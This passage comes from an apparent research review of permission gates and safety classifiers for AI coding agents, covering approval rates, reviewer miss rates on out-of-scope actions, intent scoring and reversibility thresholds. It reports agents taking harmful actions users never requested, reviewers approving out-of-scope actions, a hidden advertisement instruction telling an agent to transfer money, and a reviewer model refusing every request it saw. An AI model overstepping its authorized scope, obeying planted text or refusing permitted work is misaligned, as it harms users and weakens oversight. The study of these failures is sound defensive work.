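Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

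If people really do approve 86.4% of improper requests, then under the earlier cost formula it is better to allow or deny a request outright than to refer it to them, however likely the request is to be proper. Referral could be the best option only if the person caught more than about 21% of improper requests. Someone who sees three prompts instead of 720 may well catch more than that, but neither company reports having tested it.

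Tired users also switch the gate off. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had a rule with nearly the same effect, such as one allowing any Python program. OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of its own staff. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

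### When the user never states the limits

The tests so far rely partly on people's approvals or on the companies' own judgment of what is dangerous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used labels that depend on neither. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task had a fixed set of things the agent was allowed to change, and an action that targeted anything else was out of scope, whatever the reviewer decided. This avoids having to work out what a user privately intended.

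The researchers recorded the agents' actions and the reviewers' decisions. They later added one sentence to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again, without carrying them out. For one cleanup task, the added sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user Alex and to the "auth" component.

| Product | Misses, original request | Wrongful denials, original request | Misses, limits stated | Wrongful denials, limits stated |
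|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

When the researchers resubmitted the original requests unchanged, the miss rates were 67%, 92% and 80%, so chance variation between runs does not explain the improvement. Verdicts did vary, though, and Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions across three rounds of decisions.

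With the original requests, the verdicts carried almost no information about scope. Codex's reviewer denied 18 actions, and 6 of them were out of scope. A random choice of 18 would have included about 8 out-of-scope actions, because 42% of the actions it reviewed were out of scope. Treated as a two-level score, its verdicts have an AUROC of 0.48 here, while the error rates that OpenAI reported would give 0.95.

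Most of these misses reflect missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke was not in the request or any tool output. A reviewer could not have known, for example, that "old files" meant only the user's own. The benchmark omits such limits by design, so the 93% miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. It does show that a reviewer can do well on clearly dangerous actions and fail on routine ones whose limits nobody has stated.

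Using a stronger model did not help. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex's reviewer and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code's. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorized actions from a separate set of tasks, wrongful denials rose from 23 to 134.

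Adding tool outputs helped only when the limits were explicit. Nine models judged the actions by a common procedure. Adding tool outputs raised their overall miss rate from 58% to 62% with the original requests, but lowered it from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated. A command to cancel a job, for example, may contain only the job's number, while an earlier tool output shows who owns the job. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier, which protects against planted text but withholds useful information in such cases.

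Codex's separate ratings for authorization and risk help explain its remaining misses. In the second of two runs with the limits stated, its reviewer rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, which is largely correct. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, the rationale mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. This fits the rule that Vaughan describes, under which only high-risk actions explicitly need sufficient authorization. The reviewer often correctly rated an action as poorly authorized, and the gate still approved it because the damage would be small.

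Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The researchers derived the added sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users who write their own limits will leave some out, and the study did not test how the reviewers handle incomplete or incorrect limits.

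## The objection that a user's intent cannot be checked

The researchers who tested coding agents against fixed scopes had set those scopes themselves, so they knew which actions were out of bounds. Real users seldom state their limits, so a gate often has to estimate what they meant. In a position paper that reports no experiments, Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can confirm such an estimate, and they criticize systems described as having "verified" a user's intent.

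### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete the draft invoices from March." This could mean the invoices drafted in March or the invoices for work done in March, some of which the user drafted in April. The agent chooses the first reading and deletes 12 drafts. Bhatia and Neuman's argument then runs as follows:

1. Someone can check afterwards whether an action followed a rule. The log shows whether the agent had permission to delete drafts and whether all 12 files were drafts.
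2. Nobody can check afterwards whether the action matched what the user meant. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe the user's mind.
3. Calibrating a confidence value requires outcomes to compare it with.
4. The outcomes that operators can collect, such as acceptance rates and user feedback, partly measure what users tolerate.

If all four premises hold, an operator who sets a threshold on an intent score is tuning it to whether users accept the result rather than to what they meant. Suppose an agent acts on 100 requests with an intent score of 0.9 and chooses the reading the user meant in 80 of them. Those 80 users accept the result, and so do 10 of the other 20, who don't notice the mistake or don't mind it. With 90% acceptance, the score looks calibrated, although it is 10 percentage points too high as an estimate of intent. Feedback can also be wrong in the other direction,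 when users reject something they asked for because it turned out badly.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds only for rules that someone has spelled out. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and may send only the required application documents. A program can check the payment against the limit, but it can check the documents only if someone has listed which ones are required.

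Other work supports the second premise, at least against claims of certainty. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), proves that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) argues that no deterministic method can classify the intent behind ordinary language without errors. These arguments rule out a perfect check, but an imperfect confidence value can still be useful as long as it is calibrated.

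The fourth premise is weaker, because operators can also collect evidence before the agent acts. They could pause a random sample of requests and ask users which invoices they meant, without showing them the model's choice. Users would not have seen an outcome yet, so operators would not mistake tolerance of it for agreement. The answers would still be imperfect, since some users won't have thought about the difference until asked, and people change their minds, as many did in the smartphone study after reading a model's reasons.

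### Naming the reference decision

A calibrated score is always calibrated to some reference decision, so one reply to Bhatia and Neuman is to state what that decision is and claim only that the score predicts it. For example, an operator can test the claim that "there is a 70% chance that the user would choose this reading if asked."

Patil's system for chains of agents similarly enforces six properties with fixed rules, such as that no agent may pass on more authority than it received, and treats only intent as uncertain. In tests on labeled scenarios, the intent check caught 88.3% of malicious delegations after training on 190 examples, up from 1.7%. But it caught only 3 of 23 attacks that used sophisticated paraphrases, so a good result against a named reference may not carry over to new wording.

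In the invoice example, naming the reference doesn't reveal what this particular user meant. If the first reading has a calibrated score of 0.70, an agent that acts on it will still delete the wrong files for 30% of users.

Another possible reference is the decision that the available evidence supports. *DEPUTYBENCH* defines such a standard for workplace rules, although it scores agents by what the rules actually permit. At any point, the evidence may justify an action, show that it is prohibited, or be insufficient for either. If this standard were applied to intent, "ask the user" would be the correct decision for the invoices, whichever reading the user had in mind. Labelers would have to notice the ambiguity in the request, which the user evidently missed.

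### Writing the scope down in advance

Another reply is to turn part of the user's intent into a rule. If the user adds "created between March 1 and March 31", ordinary code can check every file. Stating limits in this way prevented most of the reviewers' misses in the coding-agent study.

According to Bhatia and Neuman, Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent standard for purchases by agents cryptographically binds the amount, merchant and time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that they are enforced. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but object to the name, because it may lead auditors and users to think that the open-ended instructions have been checked too.

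A written scope can still miss something the user cares about. One of the March drafts might be a template that the user copies every month, and a date range would not protect it. If a model writes the scope, as in Zhu and Wang's certificates, it still has to guess what the user meant, only earlier. Asking the user to confirm the scope would settle what they meant, but it adds another prompt for people who already approve almost everything.

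### Two results instead of one

Bhatia and Neuman's first recommendation is to report rule-conformance and the intent estimate separately. For the invoices, a gate might report "rules: pass; intent estimate: 0.70". A high intent score then cannot offset a broken rule, and readers can see which part is uncertain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar separation for risk scores, using them only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

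Bhatia and Neuman anticipate the objection that a score nobody can validate is not worth reporting. They answer that an openly uncertain estimate is more honest than the word "verified". That answer is stronger if the report also names the reference decision, because people can then test the estimate against that decision.

### Tying the threshold to reversibility

The second recommendation is to set the threshold according to whether the action can be undone. Bhatia and Neuman develop it partly as a criticism of Shi and colleagues, whose rule compares trust with risk:

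trust / risk ≥ θ.

Trust is the product of ratings from 0 to 1, including ratings for how reliable the source of the information is, how certain the model is, and where the tool comes from. Risk is the highest of three ratings, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The system runs the action if the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper cutoff, blocks it if the ratio is below a lower cutoff, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

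In one of their examples, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an agent to transfer money. Trust is 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027 and risk is 1.0, so the ratio of trust to risk is 0.027, far below the cutoff of 1.5. Their other example uses a cutoff of 1.2, and neither cutoff comes from data. Because trust cannot exceed 1, with an upper cutoff of 1.2 no action with a risk above 0.83 could run without a person's approval.

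Bhatia and Neuman are right that the survey leaves open how to calibrate the cutoff. Their objection that intent cannot be observed applies less directly, because Shi and colleagues' general formula for "intent trust" rates the tool and the data it returns, not the user's wishes. Only the advertisement example adds a term for whether the action fits what the user was doing.

Shi and colleagues treat reversibility as one of three risk factors, but Bhatia and Neuman would make it the main one, because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. This works well for the invoices. Suppose asking the user counts as 1 unit of harm. If the agent moves the drafts to a trash folder, a mistake might count as 2 units, and the threshold for acting is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The agent can act on its estimate of 0.70 and tell the user what it did. If it deletes the drafts permanently, a mistake might count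 as 100 units, which raises the threshold to 0.99, so the agent has to ask.

Reversibility also limits the harm from a poorly calibrated intent score. If the true probability for the trash folder is 0.60 instead of 0.70, the expected loss rises from 0.6 to 0.8, still less than the loss from asking. With permanent deletion, the decision depends on whether scores of 0.99 are right 99% of the time, which is very hard to establish for intent. A gate should therefore usually ask before an irreversible action if a mistake would do serious harm, however high the intent score.

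Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to harm. A thank-you note sent to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, but it does almost no harm. An agent that shuts down a payment system can restart it an hour later, after the company has lost an hour of sales. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five reversibility classes and uses them alongside severity and model confidence, not in place of either. In the cost formula, reversibility belongs inside the cost of a wrongful grant. That cost includes the harm done before the action is undone, the cost of undoing it, and any harm that remains.

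People also disagree about what counts as undoing something. Shi and colleagues rate read-only operations as low on irreversibility, whereas Bhatia and Neuman list reading an email inappropriately among the things no protocol can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of reversible actions in a task as known before the task starts. But *Can You Undo It?* points out that replacing a file with a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work, so the harm an undo would do can change while the task runs.

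The reversibility label may itself be a model's guess. *POLAR* (2026) calculates reversibility from annotated relations between tools, and compares this with a baseline in which a model answers "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". If the model gives the wrong answer, the gate applies the wrong threshold.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested confidence thresholds that vary with a general risk level. It recommends thresholds of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest. If the alternative is asking a person, 0.8 is right only when a wrongful grant is five times as bad as a referral. That ratio seems low for something like permanent deletion.

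Bhatia and Neuman also warn that if their recommendation makes mistakes easy to undo, developers may lower the threshold and let agents guess more often, while other people are harmed by the errors. They suggest counting each undone action against the agent's reputation. Nobody has yet measured whether developers do lower the threshold when mistakes are easier to undo.

### When a score crosses to another company

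Bhatia and Neuman's second argument is that an intent score loses its meaning when one company's system passes it to another's. In the apartment example, the user's assistant hands the task of collecting documents to a letting agency's agent. If the assistant attaches a score of 0.9 for the user's intent to share a bank statement, the agency receives the number without the conversation behind it. Bhatia and Neuman see three options.

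| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Trust the score | The agency relies on a judgment made under another company's norms, which it cannot check |
| Rebuild the judgment | This takes a lot of computation and is often impossible without the user's original words |
| Get the evidence too | The assistant's company has to reveal private conversations |

They conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it, because a receiver with no score has to judge for itself. They recommend either sending a protected summary of the evidence, if one proves possible, or dropping the score.

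The problem remains even when both companies are honest and their scores are well calibrated. Suppose company A runs a general assistant. Of its decisions scored 0.9, 90% are routine bookings, which are right 95% of the time, and 10% concern personal documents, which are right 45% of the time. The score is calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. Company B handles only personal documents, and its decisions scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If each company sends the agency a document request with a score of 0.9, both requests would pass a threshold of 0.85, even though company A's has a 45% chance of being right and company B's has a 90% chance.

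Sending a calibration record with the score would help. The record could name the reference decision and list how many decisions were right for each kind of request. It would contain only totals, so it would reveal much less than the conversation. If company A's record showed 45 correct decisions out of 100 on personal documents, the agency would know to disregard the 0.9. A record with only the overall result, such as 900 out of 1,000, would make the score look more trustworthy than it is on these requests.

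Even a detailed record is not enough on its own. Company A may have counted a decision as correct whenever the user accepted it, but the agency needs to know whether the applicant agreed to share the statement for a credit check. The agency would also need an independent auditor to confirm the numbers.

Past results may not fit a new case either. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that predicts from the early steps of a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. Cao left each of ten agents out of training in turn, tested the program on the omitted agent, and found no broad loss of calibration. But the program's confidence was about 14 percentage points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini and about 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. These gaps remained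 after a correction for differences in success rates, although tests on a second benchmark did not confirm them. A receiver could find such gaps only by labeling some of its own cases.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether a bare score is worse than none. The researchers trained one agent to pass an answer, its evidence and a calibrated confidence value to a second agent. On mathematics problems, the pair was right 78.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77.4% when the researchers hid the confidence value and to 73.1% when they replaced it with a random number. Accuracy was lower with random values than with hidden ones in all four setups, though by less than one percentage point in two of them.

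A calibrated value could also be very useful. In one setup with web-search questions, hiding the value from the second agent cut accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%. But Fan and colleagues had trained that agent on reports from the same first agent, and the questions had known answers. Two companies exchanging estimates of a user's intent would usually have neither advantage.

### What the AuthZEN standard can carry

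AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's set of authorization standards, offers little help to companies that want to exchange such scores. One of its standards, *Authorization API 1.0* by Gazitt and colleagues, has no confidence field, so a score would have to go in the free-form part of the reply. An enforcement point that doesn't understand that part may reject an approval but doesn't have to, so an approval with a score of 0.51 could open the resource as readily as one with 0.99. The standard also allows signed replies, but a signature only proves who sent the score and that nobody changed it.

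The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension from June 2026, adds a standard way to refer a request. A denial can include a note that the requester may apply for approval. If someone approves, the enforcement point must request a new decision before it grants access. The fields for such a denial include an expiry time and a link to a form, but no confidence value. According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), a risk evaluation can be an input to the new decision, but policy still determines the outcome.

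The extension would not resolve the request about the invoices. McGuinness designed it for missing authority, not missing information. A manager could approve the deletion without knowing which invoices the user meant, so the agent would still have to ask the user.
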